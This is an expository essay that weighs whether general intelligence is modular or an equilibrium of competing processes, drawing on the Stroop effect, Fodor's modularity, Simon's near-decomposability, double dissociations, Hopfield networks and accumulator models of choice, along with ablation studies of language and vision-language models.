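# Is general intelligence modular, or an equilibrium of competing internal processes?

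## The question and the background it needs

General intelligence here means competence across many different tasks, including tasks new to the system. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have long disagreed about how such a system is organised. On the modular view, it consists of parts with their own functions, which work largely independently and pass each other little beyond their results. On the equilibrium view, it consists of many overlapping processes, some of them pushing towards incompatible results, and its behaviour is whatever state their interaction settles into. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, trace the modern dispute to the 1980s, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for specialised, innate parts and the parallel distributed processing movement modelled the mind as a network of simple units with no such division.

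### Reading a word and naming its ink

When asked to name the ink colour of the word RED printed in green, most people answer "green", but slowly. John Ridley Stroop measured this delay, now called the Stroop effect, in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935). In his experiment, 100 students took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 solid squares, but 110.3 seconds, 74% longer, to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled other colours. In the reverse test, 70 students took only 2.3 seconds longer to read 100 colour words in mismatched ink than in black, a difference too small to count as reliable.

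A modular account starts with separate parts, one for reading and one for colour naming. Difficulty arises when they produce two different answers and the person can say only one. An equilibrium account starts with the competition between those answers. One process pushes towards "red" and the other towards "green", each weakens the other's effect, and the person speaks once one has prevailed.

Described this way, the two accounts hardly disagree. The modular account concerns what the parts are, and the equilibrium account concerns how the system gets from several processes to one outcome. Separate parts can compete, but a system can also have either property without the other. For example, a system that uses a fixed rule to send each question to exactly one part has separate parts but no competition. Processes can also compete without being separate parts if they run through the same components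 and tend towards different answers.

### A small network that fits both descriptions

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a computer model of the Stroop task that has both properties and is small enough to serve as an introduction to neural networks.

An artificial neuron, or unit, adds up the numbers it receives from other units and turns the sum into an output called its activation. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it, so a unit raises another's activation through a positive weight and lowers it through a negative one. Units form layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. In this model, a unit's activation is 1 / (1 + e^(−n)), where n is the sum of its weighted inputs plus a constant called its bias. This function keeps every activation between 0 and 1. It is steep around n = 0 and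 nearly flat when n is far below 0, so a unit with a strongly negative bias hardly responds to its input.

The network has one pathway for ink colour and one for words. The pathways share no units until the output layer, where one unit stands for "red" and another for "green". Two other units represent the instructions to name the colour or read the word, and each makes the matching pathway more responsive.

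Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Cohen and colleagues presented word examples ten times as often as colour examples because they assumed that people have had far more practice at reading than at naming colours. The word pathway ended up with the stronger weights. The training examples included no conflicts between word and ink, so the network could not learn the delay directly from them.

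The delay still appears. When the task is to name the colour, the middle units of the word pathway have a bias of −4. The word RED still sends 2.63 to its unit, which gives n = −1.37 and an activation of 0.20. When the task is to read the word, the colour pathway's middle units have the −4 bias instead. The ignored ink colour sends only 2.20 to its unit, which gives n = −1.80 and an activation of 0.14. An ignored word therefore activates its unit more than an ignored colour does, and the stronger weights further along the word pathway increase the difference.

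The model keeps a running total of evidence for each possible response. Each time step adds a random amount to the total, with an average of 0.1 × (the activation of that response's unit − the activation of its strongest rival). The first total to reach 1.0 determines the response. When a signal from the word RED leaks through, it raises the "red" unit and lowers the "green" one, so the difference shrinks and the total for "green" takes longer to reach 1.0. This is competition in the strict sense, because the two processes push towards incompatible results and strengthening one weakens the effect of the other. The activations also reach an equilibrium within a single decision, since each unit settles at a fixed value under constant input. This is a mild sort of equilibrium, because signals run only forwards and the two pathways meet only at their shared outputs.

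So the network is modular up to its last layer, which is competitive. It came out of the parallel distributed processing tradition, even though Kvalsund and Lepperød class that tradition as opposed to modularity.

A model built with two pathways cannot settle whether brains have two. Brain imaging provides more direct evidence. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve cell activity. In *Adaptation to recent conflict in the classical color-word Stroop-task*, Purmann and Pollmann (2015) scanned 18 students. They used separate tasks to locate areas that respond to colour and an area that responds to written words, then observed both during Stroop's task. Frontal and parietal regions became more active when the word and ink colour conflicted. On the trial after a conflict, interference was smaller and activity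 changed in the colour areas, but they detected no change in the word area. These results fit a brain with separate parts and an outside influence that supports the part the task needs, much as the instruction units do in the network. With only 18 participants, however, the failure to detect a change in the word area is weak evidence that none occurred.

The conflict also appears in artificial systems that nobody designed around it. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, on 90 images of colour words in conflicting ink. CLIP picked the right word for 97.8% of them and the right ink colour for only about 20%. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonwords, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. Evidently CLIP could register the colour, but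 a readable word outweighed it.

The parts of such models that process word and colour may not be separate. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) searched InternVL 3.5 4B, a small open model that takes in images and text, for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each tend to respond to one thing. The features for the colour red and those for the word RED partly overlapped. This is one colour in one model, and Hu's feature-finding tool had been built for a related model, but the result illustrates how processes can conflict while sharing some of their components. The conflict does not appear in all such models, since two larger ones in the same study, Qwen2.5 VL 32B and 72B, named every ink colour correctly.

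### Why people and language models are the main cases

Naming ink colors is a single task, but the question is about systems that can do many. The breadth in the working definition matches the meaning of general-purpose AI in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts from many countries. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), the term refers to models that can perform a wide range of tasks and are not limited to one function. The working definition also includes new tasks because a system could have a separate ready-made solution for each of a million familiar problems and still be unable to solve a new one.

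Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that for centuries the brain was the only complex intelligent system anyone could study. Language models are now another. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Han and colleagues gave six of them 46 tasks on subjects including grammar, arithmetic, computer code, people's emotions and the behaviour of physical objects. Average accuracy ranged from 81% on the physical tasks to 85% on the language tasks.

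That is good evidence of breadth but weaker evidence of ability on new problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad helps here because it sets new problems every year. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on its questions in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The same announcement calls their performance "jagged" because they still fail at some tasks that look simple. This unevenness is compatible with the definition, which requires competence across many tasks but not equal competence in all of them.

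Researchers can also read and alter every number in a model whose weights they hold, whereas they can seldom interfere precisely with a healthy human brain.

Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain artificial neurons and attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and learned weights determine how much each position contributes. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the information that "keys" is plural to the place where the verb belongs.

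A lesion is damage to a region of the brain, for instance from a stroke or surgery, and neurologists infer what the region did from what the patient can no longer do. Ablation is the counterpart in an artificial neural network. Researchers disable or replace the activity of chosen components and see what behaviour disappears. They call the components that carry out a task the circuit for that task.

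A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but only interference, such as a lesion or an ablation, can test whether the task depends on it. For example, Hu ablated a group of features in InternVL that became more active under repeated conflict. Each image held two colour words, whose ink could match or conflict with the word. After the ablation, errors on a conflicting second word rose from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when the first word also conflicted. Performance on matching words barely changed. The model evidently depended on those features to handle conflict, but they were also active in many unrelated contexts, so they were hardly reserved for that purpose.

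### Why the answer matters

People can understand a modular system one part at a time, and repair or change one part without disturbing the rest. According to Kvalsund and Lepperød, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that selection should favour specialised modules throughout the brain, because evolution can modify one without upsetting other functions. Modularity would also help an engineer who wants to correct one faulty ability in a language model.

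In one encouraging result, Han and colleagues replaced the activity of the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for a language task. Accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. But it matters how engineers find the neurons, because what a neuron responds to is a poor guide to what changing it will do. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites work by Le and Li on neurons that are more active for one human language than for others. When researchers intervened directly on those neurons, they found almost none of the language-specific effect that the activity had suggested.

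Competition between parts makes faults harder to repair, even when the parts are distinct. In the colour-word network, more practice at reading would strengthen the word pathway and so increase its interference with colour naming. No weight in the colour pathway would have changed, so someone who inspected only that pathway would not find the cause.

### Distinctions on which the evidence turns

Functional specialisation means that a part contributes much more to some kinds of task than to others. Informational encapsulation is a stronger property: a process cannot use information held elsewhere in the system, even when that information is relevant. In Cohen and colleagues' network model of the Stroop effect, the word pathway is specialised but not encapsulated. The instruction to name colours affects this pathway without shutting it off completely. During colour naming, its middle units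 rest at about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the selected pathway. The Stroop effect can look like encapsulation because the word slows people even though they know it is irrelevant.

Instructions also affect vision-language models, and sometimes they backfire. Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on images in which the written word conflicted with the ink colour. The model gave the ink colour for 60.0% of these images when simply asked for it, but for 31.1% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the word.

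**Within one decision or over learning.** Cohen and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. After a day's practice, a conflicting ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming the ink colour. After 20 days, the shape interfered strongly with naming the ink colour, and the ink colour no longer interfered with naming the shape.

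The person settled on one answer in a moment on every trial, while the relative strength of the two processes changed over 20 days. A claim that processes "reach equilibrium" therefore needs a timescale, because it may mean that activations have settled on an answer or that learning has stopped changing the weights. A language model with fixed weights can still contain processes that compete over each answer.

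A conflict between signals is different from a conflict between goals. A person doing the Stroop task has one goal, which is to name the ink colour. The reading process has no goal of its own, but it produces activation that happens to favour the wrong response. Signals can conflict at more than one point, and *An fMRI Study of Response and Semantic Conflict in the Stroop Task* (Parris, Wadsley and colleagues, 2019) separated conflict between meanings from conflict between responses. Both are conflicts between signals, whereas someone who wants to finish a novel tonight and also be rested in the morning has a conflict between goals.

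Some theories suggest the stronger reading. In *The Society of Mind*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as a collection of communicating "agents". If the parts of a mind have goals, one part may adjust its behaviour to what it expects of another, and they may reach a state where no part can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Two pathways that add numbers to a shared output unit do not do this, so evidence that they compete is not evidence that the system contains agents with rival aims.

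## What it means for a mind to be modular

Specialisation and encapsulation are two of the properties people mean when they call a mind modular. Two others are how strongly the parts affect each other and whether the connections between them cluster into groups. A system can have some of these properties and lack others, so each needs its own test.

### Fodor's modules

Jerry Fodor's 1983 book dealt with systems such as colour vision, face recognition and the parsing of sentences. He thought that perception and language were modular and that general reasoning was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives his nine marks of a module in their original order:

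1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow range of things, such as faces.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever its input arrives. An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the person is aware of its output but not of the steps that led there.
4. Fast processing: it takes half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind.
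6. Shallow outputs: it delivers simple categories such as "dog", not theoretical ones such as "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it has brain circuitry of its own.
8. Characteristic breakdowns: damage can impair it and leave other abilities intact.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on much the same schedule in every child.

Fodor counted a system as a module if it had most of these marks to an interesting degree, but he treated encapsulation as close to essential because it helps explain several of the others. A process that draws on little information can finish quickly and with little computation. If the person's goals cannot affect the process, it will run whether or not the person wants it to.

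The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines have the same length, but the one with arrowheads pointing inwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads pointing outwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The process that estimates length by eye cannot use the measurement, even though it is relevant and the person remembers it.

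The test for encapsulation is to give relevant information to another part of the mind and see whether the output of the process changes. This is difficult, partly because people report their judgements as well as their perceptions. In one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people estimated that a target was farther away after throwing a heavy ball at it than after throwing a light one. The effort probably affected their judgement rather than what they saw, because the effect did not appear in a later study in which people were told to report only how far away the target looked.

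A module may also have its own store of information, and using that store does not breach encapsulation. When a cough replaces the first "s" in "legislatures", listeners still hear the whole word. A list of English words inside the speech system could explain this. But when a cough replaces the start of a word that ends in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence continues "is on the axle" and "peel" if it continues "is on the orange". The list could not so easily explain this difference. Both are English words, so the process must be drawing on the rest of the sentence.

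A process can be encapsulated within one decision and still depend on years of learning. Adults in some non-Western societies, including Kalahari hunter-gatherers, are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Childhood experience may therefore shape how people see the lines, even though measuring them with a ruler doesn't change how they look to an adult.

Finally, the result depends on where one draws the module's boundary. People who watch a mouth say "ga" while a recording plays "ba" tend to hear "da". Vision is an outside influence here if the module is hearing, but not if it is a speech system that takes in both sound and sight. Drawing the boundary more widely is less convincing when a single flash, accompanied by two beeps, looks like two flashes, because there is no obvious single system for combining flashes with beeps.

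### Near-decomposability

One way to draw the boundaries between modules is by how strongly things interact. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through, with good but imperfect insulation between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

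His example has eight cubicles: three in room A, two in room B and three in room C. Heat flows between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 per degree of temperature difference if they share a room, but only 1 or 2 if a wall between rooms separates them. The table shows the total of these rates within each room and between each pair of rooms, with the number of pairs of neighbouring cubicles in brackets.

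| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Room A** | 200 (2 pairs) | 6 (4 pairs) | 0 |
| **Room B** | 6 (4 pairs) | 100 (1 pair) | 6 (4 pairs) |
| **Room C** | 0 | 6 (4 pairs) | 200 (2 pairs) |

Suppose the cubicles in a building's rooms start at very different temperatures. After several hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, it is nearly even throughout the building. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, it depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

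Researchers can test whether a system is nearly decomposable by disturbing one element and recording how strongly and how soon the others respond. If it is, the other elements in the same part respond first and most strongly. The building also shows that a modular system can be an equilibrium system, since each room reaches its own equilibrium long before the whole building does.

Simon used a parable to argue that we should expect this structure in complex systems. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora puts together stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. He must complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

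The advantage is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance of an interruption while adding a part. On average it takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries to add one part successfully, and each try requires all the earlier parts to be in place. If S(k) is the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of k parts, then

S(k) = T × [1 + S(k − 1)], with S(0) = 0,

which works out as S(k) = T × (T^k − 1)/(T − 1). With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,174, so Hora is nearly 2,000 times as fast. This is the calculation that Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gave to computing students at MIT. Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He had used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per completed assembly.

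The argument still holds after the correction, but it is about how complex things come to exist, and it uses no brain measurements. It assumes that unfinished work is lost unless it has reached a stable stage. Simon himself called the model's assumptions unrealistic.

Ignoring weak links can also be a mistake. In his introduction to Simon's essay, Paul Cilliers calls near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because the effects of links that cut across the parts are nonlinear and hard to predict. For example, a thermostat wire between two rooms carries almost no heat, but it can switch on a heater. Measuring the average strength of connections would miss the wire's importance.

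### Scoring a grouping by its links

Simon knew where the walls were. Nobody knows this in advance for a brain or a trained neural network, so researchers need a way to compare possible groupings. Network modularity, written Q, is a common score for this purpose:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

m is the number of links in the network, L is the number inside a given group, and d is the sum of the link counts of the group's members. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group. (d/2m)² is roughly the share one would expect if every member of the network kept its number of links but the links joined members at random.

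Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links altogether, so m = 7. Each triangle has three links inside it, so L = 3. Two of its corners have two links each and the third has three, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. If one of the two corners that carry the joining link moves into the other group, Q falls to about 0.12. Putting everything into one group gives 0. The division into two triangles clearly describes the network better than either alternative.

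The test is to search for the grouping with the highest Q and compare that score with the best scores from randomly rewired networks, since even random networks contain some clusters by chance.

Q can be misleading when all links are weighted equally. Simon's building has 13 pairs of cubicles that exchange heat directly, and only five of those pairs share a room. With equal weights, the three rooms have a Q of about 0.05, which wrongly suggests that the walls hardly matter. Weighting each link by its rate of heat flow raises Q to about 0.62. A wiring diagram without connection strengths may therefore hide a structure that dominates the system's behaviour.

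### Functional specialisation

Near-decomposability and Q don't depend on what the parts do. Kvalsund and Lepperød review AI systems made of repeated copies of one general-purpose unit. The copies are separate parts that begin with no specialised jobs, though a copy may take on a role in response to its input. They also report that AI research has no agreed definition of a module, and that in most articles the term means a unit that is both specialised and sparsely connected. This makes it easy to infer one property from the other.

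The mind also need not have a separate part for each ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people can play chess, balance a chequebook and book flights online, but that even traditional believers in mental faculties would not have assumed a separate faculty for each.

Researchers test for functional specialisation by comparing how a lesion or ablation affects different tasks. The most persuasive pattern is a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs task A and spares B, while another impairs B and spares A. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, could read regular words and made-up words perfectly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

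### How the properties come apart

Speech perception, like the word pathway in the Stroop model, appears to be specialised without being fully encapsulated, as "wheel" and "peel" suggest.

A module need not occupy one place. If the members of a company department work in six cities but talk mostly to each other, a record of their telephone calls would reveal the department, while a map of their locations would not. Simon made the same point about nerve cells, which, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. A part of the brain could be nearly decomposable from the rest and still be spread across many regions.

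Dense wiring can also hide separate functions. A tiny network might receive two numbers, a and b, and have to pass each to its own output. One middle unit holds a + b and the other holds a − b. Half the sum of the two units gives back a, and half their difference gives back b. Each unit connects to every unit in the next layer with the same strength, ignoring sign, so no grouping of the units has a Q above 0. Disabling either middle unit spoils both outputs.

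Yet the functions are perfectly separable. Setting the sum of the two middle units to zero while leaving their difference alone makes the network lose a and keep b exactly. The parts here are patterns of activity across units, so disabling one unit at a time will not reveal them. In real networks, functions may line up better with individual units. Han and colleagues' language models have densely wired layers, but a small set of individual neurons still mattered far more for language tasks than for others.

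### From a double dissociation to modules

The argument from KT and WB to separate components in reading has several premises:

1. Reading depends on distinct components, each with its own function, and on pathways between them.
2. Damage sometimes disables one component or pathway and leaves the rest working as before.
3. KT had trouble with irregular words but not with made-up words, and WB had the opposite trouble.
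4. If both kinds of word relied on the same components, damage could not produce both patterns.
5. So at least one component serves irregular words and not made-up ones, and another does the reverse.

One well-known conclusion is that people have a store of whole words and a separate set of rules for turning letters into sounds. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* states the first two assumptions explicitly. The first presupposes that there are distinct components, so the argument is more useful for identifying components than for showing that the mind has any.

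Two patients are necessary because one task may be harder than the other. From KT alone, we couldn't rule out that any damage to reading affects irregular words first. Even two patients may not be enough. Suppose one scores 90% on reading and 70% on arithmetic, while another scores 20% on reading and 40% on arithmetic. Each does better at a different task, but the second patient may have lost more of a single resource that both tasks use. This could happen if reading holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while arithmetic declines steadily. A single resource can't explain the scores if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks, provided that having more of the resource never makes performance worse. Bullinaria calls a double dissociation "strong" only if it crosses over in this way.

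Other arrangements can still produce the pattern. Bullinaria cites the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, whose list of them includes topographic maps, in which neighbouring places in the brain represent neighbouring places in the world. Damage to opposite ends of a map of the visual field would impair sight on opposite sides, but few people would conclude that each side has its own module.

### Plaut's network

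The best-known objection comes from a simulation in *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995). The simulation used concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "truth", because some patients have more trouble with the first kind and others with the second.

The network learned to pronounce 40 words by mapping letters to meanings and meanings to sounds. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten units in between. Ten further "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and moved an approximate meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. Each learned meaning became an attractor, a stable state that the network reached from a range of starting points. Concrete words differed from abstract words only in having more features of meaning, and both kinds used the same pathways.

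The network lost mainly abstract words when Plaut removed connections between the letters and the first middle layer, and mainly concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words have more features for the clean-up loop to work with, so they depend more on that loop, while abstract words depend more on the direct route from the letters.

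This is a counterexample to the fourth premise. Abstract and concrete words used the same components, but to different degrees, and that difference was enough to produce the pattern in the damaged networks' scores. Someone who saw only those scores might have wrongly concluded that the networks had one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two places that Plaut damaged did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the double dissociation correctly detected that difference. This is a fair reply, but it saves the inference by weakening its conclusion. A double dissociation then indicates functional specialisation, but not that any part serves one task exclusively, and still less that any part is encapsulated.

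Another reply is that the simulations may be too small. In a small network, a single unit may contribute so much that removing it has a large and arbitrary effect, almost as if the unit were a module. Bullinaria reports that some early simulations produced double dissociations for this reason, and that larger networks showed only a single dissociation, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Regular items reinforce each other during learning. Practice on "dint" improves a network's reading of "tint", while practice on "pint" makes it worse. A network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of middle units to avoid the arbitrary effects of removing single units. Plaut's middle layers had only ten units each, so interpreting any single lesion of his network calls for caution. Their size is less of a problem for his main result, because the way the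 two kinds of word use the two routes clearly explains it.

Even in large networks, the traditional inference from a double dissociation to separate modules can fail. Frequent practice protects an item from damage, as regularity does, so common irregular words and rare regular words are protected in different ways. Bullinaria trained networks with 100 middle units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. How quickly each kind of item failed depended on the type of damage. He concluded that damage spread across a whole network without modules can produce even a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

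Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations when researchers look for striking cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with one route and one mechanism whose damaged copies showed apparent double dissociations, which came from the two tails of an ordinary bell curve. Neuropsychologists who publish their most unusual patients could be selecting cases from the same tails.

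Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. That seems right, and it suggests that in a convincing case, damage to different places should repeatedly produce opposite deficits, which should still appear when the tasks are matched for difficulty and practice.

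### Modules as anything with a specialised function

If double dissociations reveal specialisation, one might define modules by it, as Barrett and Kurzban do in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006). They define a module as a mechanism that evolution has specialised for a function and that accepts inputs of a definable form. It need not be automatic or encapsulated. It may have access to a great deal of information in the mind but process only what comes in the right format. Their example is a system that estimates how often events happen but responds only to information expressed as frequencies. They compare modules with bodily organs. The liver, the skin and the eye all have specialised functions, but no short list of physical features describes all three.

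This definition corrects a mistake by critics, who had often shown that a mental process lacked one of Fodor's marks and concluded that it was not specialised. A process can lack one of the marks and still be specialised. The definition also makes modularity compatible with flexible use of information, at least as a matter of definition.

Critics complain that Barrett and Kurzban's definition makes modularity too easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an extreme case of a permissive definition. Barrett and Kurzban write that the brain's information-processing systems "can all be seen as modular", since each carries out specific tasks. Almost everyone accepts that vision differs from movement control, so almost everyone already accepts some modularity in this sense. The definition also risks repeating an old fault of faculty psychology, which "explained" people's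 capacity to perceive by giving them a faculty of perception.

They answer that whether a system is modular is a poor question, and that researchers should ask what its computational properties are. They still set one demanding condition, that evolution must have shaped the mechanism for its function. Writing, for example, is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading it, so a brain area that became specialised for written words through years of practice would not be a module for reading in their sense. Their account allows that it might be an older module that came to process written words as a by-product. Under a definition based on functional specialisation alone, the same area would count as specialised for reading, whatever its origin.

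## What it means for a mind to be an equilibrium of competing processes

Models of the mind have combined separate parts with competition since the 1950s. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) describes a pattern recogniser made of small programs called demons. Data demons store the input and pass it on. Computational demons calculate features of it, and each cognitive demon weighs those features as evidence for one answer, such as one letter of the alphabet. A cognitive demon with stronger evidence gives a louder "shriek", and a decision demon picks the loudest. Selfridge liked this design partly because "quasi-independent modules" are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

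Selfridge's cognitive demons compete only for the decision. They don't make each other quieter, so nothing has to settle before the decision demon chooses.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky gave conflict a larger role. *Glossary of Terms*, which collects definitions from the book, includes his Principle of Non-Compromise. The longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, and if the conflict lasts, other agents take control. *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988) illustrates this with an agent called Appearance, which compares quantities. It answers "more" when its subordinate Tall is active and "less" when Thin is active. If something looks both taller and thinner, Appearance gives no answer instead of averaging the two judgements, and the system turns to other agents.

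This describes how a conflict ends, but not as a general law. *Examining the Society of Mind* notes that Minsky did not look for one basic principle from which all of cognition would follow. Mathematical models define equilibrium more exactly, either as a state in which activity stops changing or as a set of strategies that agents with their own payoffs settle on.

### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network without layers, in which any unit may influence any other. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). At random moments, a unit adds up its input and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. For unit i, the total is

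hᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Vⱼ + bᵢ

Vⱼ is the state of unit j, Tᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to i, and bᵢ is a constant equal to unit i's outside input minus its threshold. No unit connects to itself.

Hopfield proved that such a network settles if its weights are symmetric, meaning that the weight from j to i equals the weight from i to j. The proof uses a quantity called energy:

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ − Σ bᵢ Vᵢ

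The first sum counts each pair of different units twice, once in each order, and the ½ corrects for this. When unit i switches, the energy changes by −hᵢ × (the change in Vᵢ). A unit switches on (a change of +1) only when hᵢ is positive, and off (a change of −1) only when hᵢ is negative, so every switch lowers the energy. Because the network has a finite number of on–off patterns, the energy cannot fall forever, and the network eventually reaches a pattern in which no unit switches.

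Suppose a network has two competing units, A and B. Each inhibits the other with a weight of −1 and has a constant of 0.5. The energy is 0 when both are off, 0 when both are on, and −0.5 when exactly one is on. The network therefore always ends with one unit on and the other off. If both are off at the start, the first to update turns on and keeps the other off.

Symmetry matters because the energy depends on the average of the two weights between a pair of units, while each unit responds only to the weight of its incoming connection. If these weights differ, a unit may switch in a way that raises the energy. Suppose B now excites A with a weight of +1, while A still inhibits B with a weight of −1, and the constants are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. A switches on only when B is on, and B switches on only when A is off. Starting with both off, B switches on, then A switches on, then B switches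 off, then A switches off, and the cycle repeats. The cycle passes through all four possible patterns, so none of them is stable.

Hopfield used stable patterns as memories. He set the weights so that chosen patterns became attractors, which let the network recover a whole pattern from part of it. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting points ended in a stored pattern or its exact opposite. About 10% ended in stable patterns with no obvious meaning. When he changed up to five units of a stored pattern, the network found the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. Recall became unreliable once the number of stored patterns exceeded about 15% of the number of units.

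In this network every memory contributes to the same set of weights, and no group of units belongs to one memory, so it is a clear example of a system that settles without modules. But brains have no obvious reason to keep their connections symmetric, so Hopfield also simulated 30 units with random, asymmetric weights. Most runs still reached a stable pattern. A few fell into a simple cycle, and some wandered chaotically among similar patterns. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the proof to units whose activity varies smoothly, as the firing rates of nerve cells do.

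### A choice between two answers

The leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, introduced, is a model of how people and animals choose between answers when the evidence is noisy. Each answer has a unit that accumulates evidence for it. Some of each unit's activity leaks away over time, and the units inhibit each other. For two units, A and B, Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, give equations that amount to

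rate of change of A = (input to A) − k × A − w × B + noise

rate of change of B = (input to B) − k × B − w × A + noise

where k is the leak and w is the strength of the mutual inhibition. The model can respond as soon as one unit reaches a threshold, or it can wait for a signal and give the answer whose unit is then more active.

Suppose there is no noise, the leak is 1, A receives an input of 1.0 and B receives 0.8. Without inhibition, the units would settle at 1.0 and 0.8. With inhibition of 0.5, A settles at 0.8, because 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, and B settles at 0.4, because 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. This state is a compromise in which both units stay active, and the network reaches it from any starting point. The competition nevertheless raises the ratio of A's activity to B's from 1.25 to 2.

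Now suppose the inhibition is 2 and activity cannot fall below zero, just as a nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate. If A is at 1.0 and B is at 0, the net push on B is 0.8 − 2 × 1.0 = −1.2, so B stays at 0. If B is at 0.8 and A is at 0, the net push on A is 1.0 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so A stays at 0. Either unit can therefore stay active and keep the other at 0.

The starting point decides which one does. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of the difference D = A − B while both units are active:

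rate of change of D = (w − k) × D + (input to A − input to B)

With inhibition of 0.5, this is −0.5 × D + 0.2, which brings D to 0.4 wherever it starts. With inhibition of 2, it is D + 0.2, which moves D away from −0.2, so B wins if it starts more than 0.2 ahead, and A wins if B's lead is smaller.

| Inhibition | Starting point | Final activity of A | Final activity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1.0 | 0.8 |
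| 0.5 | Any | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B ahead by less than 0.2, or not ahead | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | B ahead by more than 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

A lead of exactly 0.2 takes the network to A = 0.2 and B = 0.4, where the forces balance. This is an equilibrium but not an attractor, because the slightest disturbance sends the network towards one of the two winners.

These differences lead to predictions about how people weigh early and late evidence. If inhibition is stronger than the leak, early evidence gives one answer a lead that is hard to reverse. If the leak is stronger, early evidence fades and late evidence counts for more. If they are equal, evidence counts the same whenever it arrives. According to Bogacz and colleagues, Usher and McClelland tested this by varying when the evidence for each answer appeared. Some participants relied more on early evidence, some on late evidence, and others weighed both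 equally. Because the model can fit all three groups, these results are not a severe test of it. However, each person's balance of leak and inhibition should also predict how that person behaves in other conditions. Early evidence would also count for more if people made up their minds and stopped attending to later evidence.

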